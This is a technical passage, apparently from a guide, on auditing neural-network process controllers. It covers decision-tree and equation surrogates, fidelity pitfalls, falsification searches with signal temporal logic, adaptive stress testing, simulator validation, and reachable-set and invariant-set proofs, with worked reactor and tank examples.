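The simplest method is to run the controller in a simulator, record the measurements and the action at every step, and fit a tree to the records. Such a tree can match the records well and still control the process badly. Suppose it keeps the cooling valve slightly too far closed. The reactor drifts to 186 °C, a temperature that the original controller never allowed, so the tree has no records from there and may make a larger mistake. The remedy is to add records from the states that the tree itself reaches:

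1. Run the original controller in the simulator and record each state and action.
2. Fit a tree to the records.
3. Let the tree control the simulated process, and record the states it reaches.
4. Feed each of those states to the original controller, and add the state and the resulting action to the records.
5. Fit a new tree to all the records and return to step 3.

After a set number of rounds, the auditor keeps the tree that performed best. Step 4 needs the controller file, because plant records contain only the states the plant visited.

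Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, added a weight for each state. Their algorithm, VIPER, draws a sample of the records before each fit, and a state enters the sample more often if a wrong action there would be costly:

weight(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a)

V(s) is the expected return from state s under the original controller. Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following the original controller, and the minimum is taken over all available actions. Suppose the best action in normal operation leads to a return of 100 and the worst to 99. The weight is then 1. In an upset the two returns are 80 and −420, so the weight is 500. If 20 of 10,000 records come from upsets, they make up 0.2% of the records but about half of the weighted sample. The tree therefore uses many of its branches on upsets.

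On the video game Pong, with the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle as inputs, VIPER needed a tree of 769 nodes for a perfect score, while the same procedure without the weights needed 7,967. Bastani and colleagues prove a bound on how much return the weighted procedure can lose, but the proof does not cover decision trees, so for trees VIPER is a heuristic that worked in their tests.

The weights are only as reliable as the return estimates used to compute them. If the reward left out fouling, a wrong action that causes fouling gets a low weight. Some training methods produce no estimate of Q, and for these Bastani and colleagues use the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to each action. The weight then reflects how much more probability the network assigns to one action than to another, not the consequences of a mistake. An auditor with a simulator can measure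 those consequences directly with counterfactual runs like those on the quadruple tank.

### What a fidelity of 98 per cent can hide

Fidelity is the share of states in which the surrogate and the controller choose the same action. Suppose a controller makes one decision a minute, 1,440 a day, and a surrogate agrees with it on 98% of them. The two then differ on about 29 decisions a day. If these are spread evenly over quiet operation, they may not matter, because the next decision corrects each of them. But they can also all fall within one half-hour upset:

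| Conditions | Decisions | Agreements | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | 1,410 | 1,410 | 100% |
| Upset | 30 | 1 | 3% |
| Whole day | 1,440 | 1,411 | 98% |

This surrogate describes how the controller runs a quiet plant but gives almost no accurate information about how it handles an upset. Its average fidelity looks even better over a longer record. If the surrogate is wrong throughout one 30-minute upset in a 30-day month and right the rest of the time, its fidelity for the month is 99.93%.

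Bastani and colleagues give an extreme example in which the surrogate with higher fidelity is the worse controller. In simplified form, a corridor has a prize at its right-hand end and a slightly larger one behind a door near its left-hand end. The original controller walks left and goes through the door. A surrogate that always walks left agrees with the original everywhere except at the door, where it keeps walking and so earns nothing. A surrogate that always walks right disagrees with the original almost everywhere but earns nearly as much as the original.

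An auditor should therefore report fidelity separately for upsets, start-ups and sensor faults, with the number of decisions behind each figure. If the surrogate agrees with the controller on all of 300 independent upset decisions, the true disagreement rate is probably below 1%, at 95% confidence. Consecutive minutes of one upset are not independent, though, so ten half-hour upsets give much weaker evidence than 300 separate ones. For a valve that can take any position, the report also has to state how close two positions must be to count as agreement.

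Running the controller and the surrogate from the same starting state, with the same disturbances, gives a more direct comparison. If the controller holds the peak temperature to 184 °C and the surrogate lets it reach 197 °C, the difference matters even if the surrogate's fidelity is high.

### Explaining a controller or taking its place

A surrogate can serve as an explanation while the network keeps running the plant, or it can replace the network. An auditor needs different evidence in each case.

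An auditor can use a surrogate as a source of hypotheses about the network. If the tree opens the cooling valve when the temperature rises quickly, the auditor can vary the rate of rise in the network's inputs and see whether the network does the same. A failure found in the surrogate also needs to be checked in the network. Bastani and colleagues trained a network on a simplified Pong with a wall in place of the opponent, then used VIPER to turn it into a tree of 31 nodes. Both played perfectly in test games. A solver then searched all permitted starting positions and found one near the edge of the screen from which the tree moved the paddle back and forth and could miss the ball. The original network did not fail from that position, but Bastani and colleagues say they have no way of knowing whether it fails from others. Proofs about small models are much easier than proofs about large ones,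 but a proof about the tree does not apply to the network.

Once the tree replaces the network, auditors need to check how well the tree performs, not how closely it matches the network. Bastani and colleagues could see which branch of their tree caused the miss, so they repaired the tree by adding one test at the top that chose a safer action in that region. The solver then found no further failures. Making the paddle slightly longer also removed the failure, which in a plant would correspond to fitting a larger cooling valve instead of changing the controller.

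A replacement can also inherit the original's faults. Bastani and colleagues also tested a network and a tree on balancing a pole on a moving cart. Both had perfect scores, but the score required only that the pole stay up, and neither controller was stable in the engineer's sense of settling at the target. Imitating the network more closely would not have helped, so they trained a new tree on a conventional controller that was stable near the upright position.

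Size limits both uses. A tree of 769 nodes has 385 end points, each with its own rule. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) objects that a person can trace a single decision through a deep VIPER tree but cannot work through the whole tree by hand. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) argues that VIPER's trees are larger than their performance requires. Bastani and colleagues needed a tree of 9,757 nodes for a simulated running robot with continuous actions, and it still scored about 4% less than the network. That tree is as opaque as the network for most purposes, although a computer can check it more easily.

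Trees can also wear out valves. With the two branches for the cooling valve above, the valve jumps between half open and fully open when the rate of rise hovers around 0.5 °C a minute. Using a linear formula at each end point instead of a fixed position reduces the problem, and Bastani and colleagues did this for the stable version of the cart.

### Formulas found by genetic programming

In *Interpretable Policies for Reinforcement Learning by Genetic Programming*, Hein, Udluft and Runkler (2017), of Siemens and the Technical University of Munich, searched for policies written as short equations. They had gas and wind turbines in mind, where trusted low-level controllers keep the machine stable and experts choose the higher-level strategy. The researchers expected these experts to accept a learned strategy more readily if they could read it.

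Their method first fits neural networks to recorded data, to serve as a model of the process. It then runs an evolutionary search like SANE's, except that the population consists of equations instead of neurons and each equation controls the model on its own. A measure of complexity counts every variable, constant, addition, subtraction and multiplication as 1, a division as 2 and an if-statement as 5. The equation

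force = 10 × angle + 2 × speed

thus has a complexity of 7. The search returns the best equation at each level of complexity, so an engineer can see how much performance each extra term buys.

For comparison, Hein and colleagues trained a neural-network policy on the same model and used genetic programming to imitate it. On an easy problem, driving an underpowered car up a hill, imitation did about as well as the direct search. The simplest policy that reached the top pushed in the direction the car was already moving. On the cart-and-pole problem, the direct search gave better equations at almost every level of complexity, and its results varied less from run to run.

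Plain imitation did badly in this comparison, but a more careful version might not. The imitators learned only from states that the network had visited and weighted every state equally, so they lacked both of the features that VIPER relies on.

In the model of the cart and pole, the network did slightly better than the equations, with a penalty of 27.1 against a median of up to 27.5 for equations of complexity 13 and above. On the true dynamics, the median equation of complexity 11 or more beat the network. Hein and colleagues conclude that the network had exploited inaccuracies in the model, and that the equations were too simple to do so. An opaque policy that loses its lead over a short equation in an independent simulator may also have exploited model inaccuracies. Ten separate runs of the search produced equations with the same variables in nearly the same proportions.

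The hardest test was the Industrial Benchmark, a simulation that Siemens researchers designed to be as difficult as real industrial control without copying any one machine. The policy adjusts three settings, called velocity, gain and shift, while an outside load that it cannot influence keeps changing. Its reward is

r = −(consumption) − 3 × (fatigue)

so wear costs three times as much as fuel or power, and settings that reduce one tend to increase the other. The effects are noisy and partly delayed, and some of the state is hidden. To make up for this, the process model receives the last 30 values of all six observable quantities, 180 numbers in total. A readable equation can use only a handful of them, so the search has to find out which past values matter. Hein and colleagues report that the direct search beat imitation here too, and that imitation gave unstable and unsatisfactory results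 on the more complex tasks.

Members of the same group had earlier used fuzzy rules, which can apply partially. If a temperature counts as 0.7 "high" and 0.3 "normal", and the rules for "high" and "normal" open a valve to 80% and 20%, the valve opens to 62%. Such rules read almost like an operator's instructions, and they avoid the jumps in output that a decision tree produces. But someone often has to decide beforehand how many rules to allow, which measurements they use, and where "high" begins. Hein and colleagues turned to equations partly for this reason.

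### The case for readable models from the start

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that high-stakes decisions should use a readable model from the start, not an opaque one explained afterwards. She reasons that a readable surrogate that matched the opaque model perfectly would make the original unnecessary, and that any other surrogate is wrong for some inputs, often without its user knowing which. She also disputes that readable models must perform worse, at least when the inputs are meaningful quantities rather than, for example, raw pixels.

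Process measurements are meaningful in this way, since every input has a name and a unit. But Rudin wrote mainly about single decisions, such as those made in courts and hospitals. A controller acts again every minute on a state that its earlier actions helped to create, so her claim about performance needs to be tested separately in process control.

Several recent designs allow at least a partial test. They build a known control structure into a learned policy, much as the bounded derivative network builds the sign of the gain into a process model. Each design still contains a neural network, so none is as readable as Rudin asks. All the results below come from simulations by the designs' own developers.

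*Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* describes a recipe for a polymerisation batch with three phases and 14 adjustable numbers. These include how fast to increase the feed, what temperature to hold, how strongly the temperature controller reacts, and when to move to the next phase. A network chooses all the numbers for a phase before that phase begins, so an operator can read the plan and compare it with the permitted ranges before it runs.

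The researchers gave an opaque policy that sets the feed and coolant temperatures directly the same tuning effort of 288 training runs. Only 58 of the resulting policies finished all 50 test batches within five hours each, and the best of them broke a limit in 1.54% of states and took longer than the manual recipe. The optimised recipes broke no limits and finished more than an hour sooner than the manual one. With no failures in 50 batches, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 6%, by the same calculation as for the 300 upset decisions. A nonlinear MPC with an exact model was faster than any of the learned policies, so the recipe structure did sacrifice some speed compared with the ideal, but not compared with the trained opaque policies.

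In *Control-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Processes*, a network sets the gains of two PID controllers at every step, one controlling the product concentration in a simulated reactor and the other the volume. In the paper's experiments, this network needed 16 units per layer, while a network that set the coolant temperature and feed directly needed 128 to train comparably well. On a test with unfamiliar set points, the network with PID controllers had a penalty of 1.33 (lower is better), against 2.08 for the direct network and 1.77 for a PID controller with fixed gains. With an unmeasured change in the feed, its penalty was 1.38, against 1.76 for the direct network.

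The design then failed at a higher operating point. Above a coolant temperature of about 390 K, a second reaction consumes the product, so more heat raises the concentration less and eventually lowers it. The process gain therefore shrinks and then changes sign. The network had never trained in this region and kept the controller's gain large and positive, and the loop became unstable. The loop with fixed gains also became unstable. Training that included this region fixed the problem.

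A plot of the gains shows that the controller failed because it kept reacting strongly where it should have reacted weakly. The readable structure made this cause visible but did not prevent the failure. The permitted range for that gain was −5 to 25. It had to include some negative values for the region beyond the maximum, but those values would also allow a gain of the wrong sign in normal operation. An auditor could ask for a range that depends on the operating point.

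**A start from PI control.** Bras, Louw and Bradshaw (2024), in *Safe, visualizable reinforcement learning for process control with a warm-started actor network*, a poster from Stellenbosch University, begin with a PI controller, whose output forms a flat plane when plotted over the present and the accumulated error. They fit a network to this plane and then train it, which bends the plane into a curved surface. With two inputs, an engineer can look at the whole policy in one picture. The valve receives a mixture:

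u = h × (network's output) + (1 − h) × (PI output)

With h = 0.3, a network output of 90% and a PI output of 40% give a valve position of 55%. Since both outputs lie between 0 and 100%, the network can move the valve at most 30 percentage points from the PI controller's output, and an auditor can verify this without examining the network's weights. Bras and colleagues give no figures for how much the training improved control, so readers cannot tell from the poster how much the limit reduces that improvement.

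**Affine networks.** Braniff and Tian (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning-based Control via Y-wise Affine Neural Networks (YANNs)*, start from MPC with a linear model. Its solution divides the possible states into regions, and in each region a fixed linear formula gives the best move. An affine network reproduces these formulas exactly. Braniff and Tian then add a small ordinary network to each region, with pairs of units that cancel each other so that its output is zero at first and the policy matches the original controller. Training gradually changes this output, so the trained policy is the original controller plus an opaque correction. An auditor can measure the size of this correction by subtracting the original formula's output from the policy's.

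They tested the design on a simulated reactor modelled on a real incident. Above 480 K, a second reaction in the reactor runs away. The affine policy never crossed this limit during training, while an opaque policy crossed it once in one trial and nine times in another. After 50 training runs, the affine policy had an average cost of 92 on ten test cases, compared with 664 and 604 for the two opaque ones. Fifty runs are very few for a policy that starts from random weights, so the gap is better evidence of how safely and quickly the policies train than of the best an opaque policy could eventually achieve.

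Braniff and Tian also measured the affine policy before training, when it was still plain linear MPC, which allows the fairest test of Rudin's claim. On the reactor, its average cost was 94. Training therefore reduced the cost by about 2%, made four of the ten cases slightly worse, and added more than 3,000 parameters that nobody can interpret. A plant owner who kept the linear controller would lose very little performance. On their other test, a pendulum, training made almost no difference in eight of ten cases, but in the other two it cut the cost from about 1,350 to 127. If those two cases were upsets in a plant, the owner would have good reason to want the learned correction or look for a readable rule that handles them equally well.

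## Searching simulations for failures

Fifty test batches are enough to compare two controllers, but a failure that occurs once in a thousand batches will probably not appear among them. Falsification is a direct search for such failures. A program varies the disturbances, faults and starting states in a simulator until the controller breaks a stated requirement. The auditor must first choose the requirements and the faults the program may use.

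### Deciding what to look for

Chemical engineers use a hazard and operability study (HAZOP) to list what can go wrong in a plant. A team goes through the plant drawing one pipe or vessel at a time and applies guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse" to each flow, temperature and pressure. For the cooling water to a reactor, "less flow" might be caused by a blocked filter, a worn pump or a sticking valve. The team then writes down the consequences and the safeguards. They can work out how a PID loop will respond to a blocked filter without running a simulation, but they can't do this for an opaque policy, so each line of the HAZOP becomes a scenario to simulate.

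System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts from the controller's commands. Nancy Leveson developed it on the view that accidents come from inadequate control as well as from broken parts. The analyst names the losses to prevent, draws the control structure, lists the unsafe control actions, looks for their causes and derives safety requirements. A command can be unsafe in four ways, shown here for a learned controller's command to open the cooling valve of a reactor that produces heat:

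| How the command is unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Missing | The valve stays where it is while the temperature rises, because a stuck thermometer shows a constant value |
| Given in the wrong situation | The valve opens fully during start-up, the reaction stops, and unreacted feed builds up |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The valve opens only after the controller has raised the feed rate |
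| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The valve closes once the temperature starts to fall, although much unreacted feed remains |

The search takes its faults mainly from HAZOP and its requirements mainly from STPA. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) extends STPA to how developers collect data and train the network. For example, the cause in the table's second row might be a training simulator that never included a start-up.

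In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) adapted the method to learned policies by dividing the task into phases and testing each under increasing disturbance. They simulated a delivery drone flying around a tree, with 20 flights in each condition. The drone succeeded in every flight in calm air and in a light breeze, but its success rate fell to 95% at a wind speed of 4.5 m/s, 55% at 9 m/s and 40% at 18 m/s. They concluded that the drone was safe up to 4.5 m/s, but with one failure in 20 flights the true failure rate could be as high as 22%. Even in calm air, the drone came closer to the tree than the 0.25 m minimum, and these flights still counted as successes, so the success rate did not measure whether the drone met that requirement.

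### From a hazard to a margin

A search program needs a requirement that it can evaluate. Suppose the hazard is an overheated reactor, and the engineers require the temperature to return below 150 °C within 10 minutes whenever it rises above that value. Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for such requirements. As *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) explains, STL combines inequalities on measured values with operators that carry time limits. The main operators are "always", "eventually" and "until". In STL, the requirement is "always, eventually within 10 minutes, T < 150".

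STL also gives each simulated run a margin, which is positive if the run meets the requirement and negative if it breaks it. For the inequality T < 150, the margin at any moment is 150 − T. "Eventually" takes the largest value in its time window, and "always" takes the smallest value over the run:

margin = min over t of [ max over s from t to t + 10 of (150 − T(s)) ]

Here is a short trace with a reading every five minutes:

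| Time, min | Temperature, °C | 150 − T | Largest value in the next 10 min |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 144 | 6 | 6 |
| 5 | 153 | −3 | −3 |
| 10 | 158 | −8 | 3 |
| 15 | 154 | −4 | 7 |
| 20 | 147 | 3 | 8 |
| 25 | 143 | 7 | – |
| 30 | 142 | 8 | – |

The last two rows have no complete window. The smallest value in the final column is −3, so the run breaks the requirement by 3 degrees. The temperature was too high at minute 5 and still too high at minute 15. If it had fallen to 149 °C by minute 15, the margin would have been +1.

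The margin is measured in degrees, not minutes, so a reactor that stays at 153 °C all day would also score −3. A brief rise to 300 °C would pass if it ended within 10 minutes, so the auditor also needs a requirement on the peak. When requirements are combined, the overall margin is the smallest of the individual ones. If pressure is 0.2 bar below its limit and temperature is 5 degrees below its own, the search will focus on pressure only because 0.2 is less than 5. Khandait, Lyu and colleagues (2025) call this the scale problem in *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report*, which covers a yearly competition between falsification programs. Dividing each margin by the normal range of its variable reduces the problem.

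Some developers also use STL margins as the reward in training. An auditor of such a controller should write the requirements from scratch, using the hazard analysis, because a mistake in the original formula would otherwise appear in both training and testing.

### Random sampling

The simplest search draws scenarios at random and counts the failures. *Structured Representation Learning for Behavior Cloning* (Beja-Battais, Grossetête and Vayatis, 2026) applied this method to a simulated pressurised water reactor whose output follows electricity demand. An optimising controller regulates the reaction by adjusting the amount of neutron-absorbing boron in the reactor's water. The researchers, from the reactor builder Framatome and Université Paris-Saclay, trained four neural networks to imitate this controller. The axial offset, which is the imbalance of power between the top and bottom of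 the core, had to stay within a strict safety limit.

Each network controlled 1,000 simulated runs of 48 hours. The best network broke the limit in 22 runs and the worst in 78, whereas the original controller never broke it. The 1,000 runs add up to 2,000 days of operation, so even the best network had a failed run about every three months. All four networks imitated the original almost equally well, so how closely a network imitated it was a poor guide to safety. When the networks only supplied a first guess to the optimiser, three of the four combinations had no failures and the other had four failures.

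An auditor can estimate a controller's failure rate by running randomly sampled simulations. If 1,000 runs produce no failure, the true rate is below 0.3% per run at 95% confidence, but if each run covers 48 hours, that could still mean a failure every 22 months. Showing that the controller fails less than once in 100 years would take about 55,000 runs without a failure. At 20 seconds per run, the time reported for one of these simulations, that takes 13 days on one computer.

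The rate also applies only to the kind of scenario sampled. Beja-Battais and colleagues varied the power demand and the state of the core but not the condition of the equipment, so their figures do not cover a stuck valve.

### Searching for the smallest margin

An optimiser can use the margin to direct the search. If slightly changing a pattern of disturbances lowers the margin from 4 to 3, the optimiser continues in that direction until the margin falls below zero. To keep the search manageable, engineers usually describe each disturbance by a few numbers, for example the feed temperature at seven evenly spaced times with straight lines between them. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) notes that the margin is generally neither smooth nor convex. It can have many low points, and the optimiser may stop at one that is still above zero.

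*Gray-box Adversarial Testing for Control Systems with Machine Learning Component* (Yaghoubi and Fainekos, 2018) compared several searches on a simulated steam condenser. The controller was a neural network with internal memory, trained to imitate a conventional controller. The steam flow could vary only between 3.99 and 4.01, and the pressure had to stay between 87 and 87.5 from 30 to 35 seconds.

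They tried random sampling and simulated annealing, which makes random changes, keeps those that lower the margin and occasionally accepts one that raises it. They then added gradient steps to both. After each simulation, a gradient step finds the moment when the pressure is closest to breaking the requirement, calculates how the earlier steam flow affects the pressure at that moment, and changes the flow to lower the margin.

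| Search | Runs that found a violation | Average simulations per run |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 0 of 50 | 600 |
| Simulated annealing | 0 of 50 | 600 |
| Random sampling with gradient steps | 50 of 50 | 87 |
| Simulated annealing with gradient steps | 50 of 50 | 62 |

The violations were about 0.002 in a band 0.5 wide, small enough that an engineer might reasonably ignore them. More importantly, random sampling greatly underestimated the worst case. The smallest margin it found averaged 0.084, which would have suggested that the pressure always stayed well within its limits. Gradient steps alone, starting from three constant steam flows, also found no violations, though they reduced the margin to between 0.0002 and 0.0003.

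The condenser remains a hard test. In the 2025 competition, each program had ten attempts of up to 1,500 simulations. FReaK found a violation in all ten attempts, after 45 simulations on average. It fits a simpler model to the simulations, calculates the set of states that this model can reach, and runs the most dangerous trajectory in the original simulator. The other programs with reported results found no violations, including ATheNA, whose developers had given it a hint to look for large swings in steam flow near the end of the run.

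A margin search gives the auditor a specific scenario to replay and study. It doesn't give a failure rate, because it deliberately concentrates on bad cases. If it finds nothing, the controller may be safe or the search may be too weak. One competitor, Part-X, also estimates what share of the possible inputs leads to failure. Its 95% range for the condenser was zero to zero, although FReaK had found violations. On a benchmark with a line of cars, Part-X found violations in nine of ten attempts and again gave a range of zero to zero. Such a range means failures occupy a negligible share of the possible inputs, but a plant could still encounter one if its disturbances tend to resemble the inputs that cause failure.

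An auditor can test how well a search finds failures by planting a fault in the controller. For example, the auditor could alter the controller to close the cooling valve at one rare combination of temperature and feed rate. A good search should find the resulting failure. A search that misses it provides little evidence about the unaltered controller.

### The most likely failure

A margin search may return a scenario that would never happen, such as four independent sensors failing in the same minute. Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure instead. Lee (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, describes the method and its use on a prototype system for preventing aircraft collisions. It trains a second learner by reinforcement learning, but this learner chooses the disturbances, and its goal is to make the controller fail. In a common form, its reward is:

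- at each step, log p(disturbance), where p is the probability of the chosen disturbance
- at the end, 0 if the controller has failed, and otherwise −α − β × (distance from failure)

The large penalty α makes finding a failure the priority. Until the learner finds one, the last term guides its search, and the logarithms favour likely disturbances over unlikely ones. Suppose a thermometer has random errors with a standard deviation of 1 °C, and a failure follows from either of two sequences of errors, 2, 2 and 2 degrees or 4, 0 and 0 degrees. Leaving out a constant common to both, their log-probabilities are −(4 + 4 + 4)/2 = −6 and −16/2 = −8. The three moderate errors are therefore about seven times as likely as the single large one, and the learner will favour them.

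The method returns a likely path to failure, and engineers can judge whether the plant could follow it. It does not return the total probability of failure, since many less likely paths may together be more probable than that one. The ranking of paths also depends on the probabilities the engineers supply. If they assume a valve sticks once in 50 years when it sticks every winter, the learner will avoid the failure that matters most. When the method finds no failure, the auditor has the same uncertainty as with a margin search.

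Lee also describes a differential version, which looks for disturbances that make one system fail but not another. A plant owner could use it to compare a learned controller with the PID loops it would replace, to separate the hazards the controller adds from those the plant already has.

### Tests with equipment faults

Montana, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Control for Natural Circulation in a Marine Pressurised Water Reactor*, studied a controller meant specifically for use after a fault. If a submarine reactor loses a coolant pump, the usual response is to shut the reactor down, which creates other dangers for the vessel. The alternative is to continue at low power and rely on natural circulation, in which hot water rises and cool water sinks. The researchers, from the University of Sheffield and Rolls-Royce, used a simplified simulation with two cooling loops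 and eight heaters in place of the reactor. The controller received the vessel's tilt and recent temperatures from both loops. Training rewarded it for each heater that was on and penalised it when the temperature exceeded its limit.

The policy kept the temperature under control in tests of cold and overheated starts at several angles. A further run tilted the vessel by 35 degrees and then reduced the cooling capacity of a heat exchanger. The policy responded to both changes by switching off heaters. This shows that it responded sensibly to one equipment fault at one moment, but it doesn't provide a failure rate.

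In the more demanding sensor tests, the researchers used the network's gradients at each step to choose the temperature error that would make the policy least certain of its action. After the initial transient, a policy trained with errors of 1 K kept the temperature below the limit with errors of 4 K, but larger errors took it over the limit. The transient is the period of most concern for a controller that takes over after a pump failure. Because the errors were chosen to cause uncertainty rather than to raise the temperature, a search that minimised the distance to the temperature limit might find a smaller error that takes the temperature over it.

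Montana and colleagues also fitted a decision tree to the policy that matched up to 97% of the recorded actions. The tree switched on all the heaters when one loop was much hotter than the other. The researchers considered this acceptable because such a difference is physically impossible, but a failed thermometer could make it appear in the measurements. If both loops are near their limit and one sensor falsely reads cold, the policy might turn the heating up to maximum. As with any surrogate, an auditor would have to check this on the network itself. If the network does the same, the auditor would also need to find out whether the high-temperature trip uses that thermometer.

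Jang, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *DEPLOY-RL*, tested a much wider range of faults on hundreds of learned policies. One simulated plant was the Tennessee Eastman process, the chemical plant model that Conradie used. They applied its 21 standard disturbances together with sensor noise and sticking valves. The other was a model of a paper machine with noisy, delayed and drifting signals. Their search concentrates on the boundary between safe and unsafe conditions, especially where the plant is likely to operate. A statistical test then passes the policy, rejects it or is inconclusive. If it is inconclusive, a conventional controller runs the plant.

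The search used 152 simulations, compared with 400 for random or grid sampling. Unsafe policies made up 4.4% of those it passed, compared with 8.6% for the best competing method. The search reached a definite decision on 88.6% of policies.

"Unsafe" has a particular meaning in these figures. A policy counts as unsafe if it fails in more than 5% of scenarios, about 70% of which are normal operation. A scenario counts as a failure if this score falls below 0.8:

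score = 1 − (0.5 × share of time outside limits + 0.3 × severity of the worst cases + 0.2 × recovery time as a share of the run)

A run that spends 10% of its time outside the limits, with values of 0.2 for the other two terms, scores 0.85 and passes. This may be reasonable for a quality limit such as paper moisture, but for reactor pressure an auditor would want a separate requirement with no averaging. The method's statistical guarantee caps the chance of passing an unsafe policy at 10%, but it assumes that the policy is drawn at random from the same population as the calibration policies. A plant that trains 50 policies and submits the one with the highest return does not meet this assumption.

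### When the simulator is wrong

The main limit of every search described here is that it shares the simulator's errors. A strategy that exploits such an error, rather than real process behaviour or a flaw in the reward, passes every time. The invented distillation policy with its steam pulses would have passed in its original simulator for this reason. Errors can also produce false alarms, but engineers can investigate those, unlike the failures a search misses.

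Data-centre cooling provides some evidence that the problem occurs in practice. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) reports that simplified assumptions about the load inflate simulated performance, and that learned control has degraded in the field as conditions changed.

The most direct remedy is a second, independently built model. The auditor should replay the original simulator's failures in it and also repeat the whole search, because the controller may fail under different disturbances in the second model. If the controller fails in only one model, the difference between the models identifies a quantity to measure on the plant.

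Another remedy is to let the search vary the simulator's uncertain parameters within ranges fitted to plant data. If a year of records puts a condenser's heat transfer between 65% and 100% of its clean value, the search can choose any value in that range as well as choosing the disturbances. *Toward Multiphysics-Informed Machine Learning for Sustainable Data Center Operations* (2025) describes fitting models of fans, pumps and cooling towers to operating data in this way.

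The fitted simulator also needs to be checked against records that were not used to fit it. Jang and colleagues compared their paper-machine model with such production records on the spread of each variable, how each variable changed from one moment to the next, and the response to a step change. The step response is the most informative for a learned controller, because a model that only reproduces the operators' habits can still pass the other two checks.

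An auditor can use recorded upsets to test the simulator and the controller together. The auditor takes the disturbances from a past event, such as the feed composition and the cooling-water temperature, and runs them through the simulator with the old controller. Suppose the reactor peaked at 171 °C but the simulation peaks at 163 °C, so the simulator underestimates this kind of upset by 8 degrees. If the learned controller then stays 5 degrees below its limit in a simulation of the same event, it has not passed, because that margin is smaller than the simulator's error. This replay has to leave out the old controller's valve movements, because the learned controller must make its own. Once its moves differ from the recorded ones, the plant's measurements can no longer confirm the simulated temperatures, so the comparison is most reliable for the first minutes of the upset.

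## Mathematical proofs about the controller and the plant together

A proof covers every state and disturbance in a stated range, including combinations that no simulation has tried, whereas a falsification search can miss a failure. An engineer needs the controller, the plant and the requirement in mathematical form to write a proof. The weights describe the controller exactly, but the plant model is an approximation, as it is in a simulation.

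Proofs about the network alone are easier but establish less. An auditor might prove that a network never opens an outlet valve beyond 70% while the tank is less than 60% full, and still not know whether the tank can run dry, because that depends on how the plant responds to each valve position and what the controller does next.

### Reachable sets and invariant sets

The reachable set contains every state that the plant and controller together can enter from given starting states and disturbances. A program calculates it one control step at a time. At each step, it finds every action the controller could take from the current set of possible states, then every state that those actions and the disturbances could produce. The exact set usually has a complicated shape, so the program encloses it in a simpler, larger one. If the larger set doesn't overlap the unsafe region, neither does the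 exact set. If it does overlap, the result is inconclusive, because the overlap may contain only states that the enclosure added.

A reachable set calculated for 50 steps does not cover step 51. An invariant set removes this limit because it is a set of states that the plant never leaves once inside, as long as the disturbances stay in their range. The proof requires checking only one step, because if every state in the set leads to a state in the set, the plant stays in the set at every later step.

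### A tank controlled by two hidden units

An invented tank holds 1,000 litres. Its level h is in per cent, and the inflow d varies between 40 and 60 litres a minute. Once a minute the controller sets the outflow u, also in litres a minute. One litre is 0.1% of the tank, so the next level is

h' = h + 0.1(d − u)

The controller is a very small network:

u = 50 + 2·ReLU(h − 50) − ReLU(50 − h)

ReLU(x) equals x if x is positive and zero otherwise. Below a level of 50 the formula reduces to u = h, and above 50 it reduces to u = 2h − 50. Putting these into the tank equation gives

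h' = 0.9h + 0.1d below 50

h' = 0.8h + 0.1d + 5 above 50

Both expressions increase with h and d, so the extreme values occur at the ends of the ranges.

| Level now | Lowest next level | Highest next level |
|---|---|---|
| 40 to 50 | 0.9 × 40 + 4 = 40 | 0.9 × 50 + 6 = 51 |
| 50 to 60 | 0.8 × 50 + 4 + 5 = 49 | 0.8 × 60 + 6 + 5 = 59 |

Every tank level between 40 and 60 leads to a level between 40 and 59. The range from 40 to 60 is therefore invariant, so a level that starts in it never leaves.

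A calculation that ignores how u depends on h fails to prove this. Suppose a program records only that h lies between 40 and 60 and that u lies between 40 and 70. The lowest next level is then 40 + 0.1(40 − 70) = 37, and the highest is 60 + 0.1(60 − 40) = 62. The figure of 37 combines the lowest level with the largest outflow, which the network never does. The program can't rule out that combination because it has discarded the relation between h and u, so its range of 37 to 62 doesn't prove that the level stays between 40 and 60.

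Splitting the range into 20 pieces, each one percentage point wide, helps at the top but not at the bottom. The lowest piece still gives 40 + 0.1(40 − 41) = 39.9. The better remedy is to keep track of the dependence. For levels from 40 to 50, the program can write h = 45 + 5s, where s lies between −1 and 1. The outflow is then 45 + 5s with the same s, and

h' = 45 + 5s + 0.1(d − 45 − 5s) = 40.5 + 4.5s + 0.1d

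This gives exactly 40 to 51. Many tools do the same with Taylor models, which are polynomials in several such variables plus an interval that covers the remaining error. The method in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) alternates between bounding the network's action and following the plant until the next action, and uses Taylor models for both.

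If the inflow drops to 35, the level goes from 40 to 0.9 × 40 + 3.5 = 39.5, which is outside the range, and it keeps falling towards 35 if the inflow stays there. The proof was correct, but it assumed an inflow of at least 40. With the inflow at 40, an unnoticed leak of 5 litres a minute would have the same effect. So would a level sensor that reads 2 points too high, although the level would fall more slowly at first, from 40 to 39.8.

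An auditor can redo the calculation for inflows from 35 to 60 and find that the range of levels from 35 to 60 is invariant. Engineers then have to decide whether the outlet pump can run safely at a level of 35. If it can't, the plant needs a low-inflow alarm, because the proof assumes that inflow won't fall too low.

### Lyapunov and barrier functions

For a tank with one state variable, an invariant range of levels is easy to guess. In a reactor with several temperatures and concentrations, the invariant set can have an awkward shape, and engineers describe it with a function of the state.

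A Lyapunov function V proves that the plant settles at a target state x*. It has to meet three conditions, where x' is the state that follows x under the controller:

V(x*) = 0

V(x) > 0 for every other state x

V(x') − V(x) < 0 for every state x other than x*

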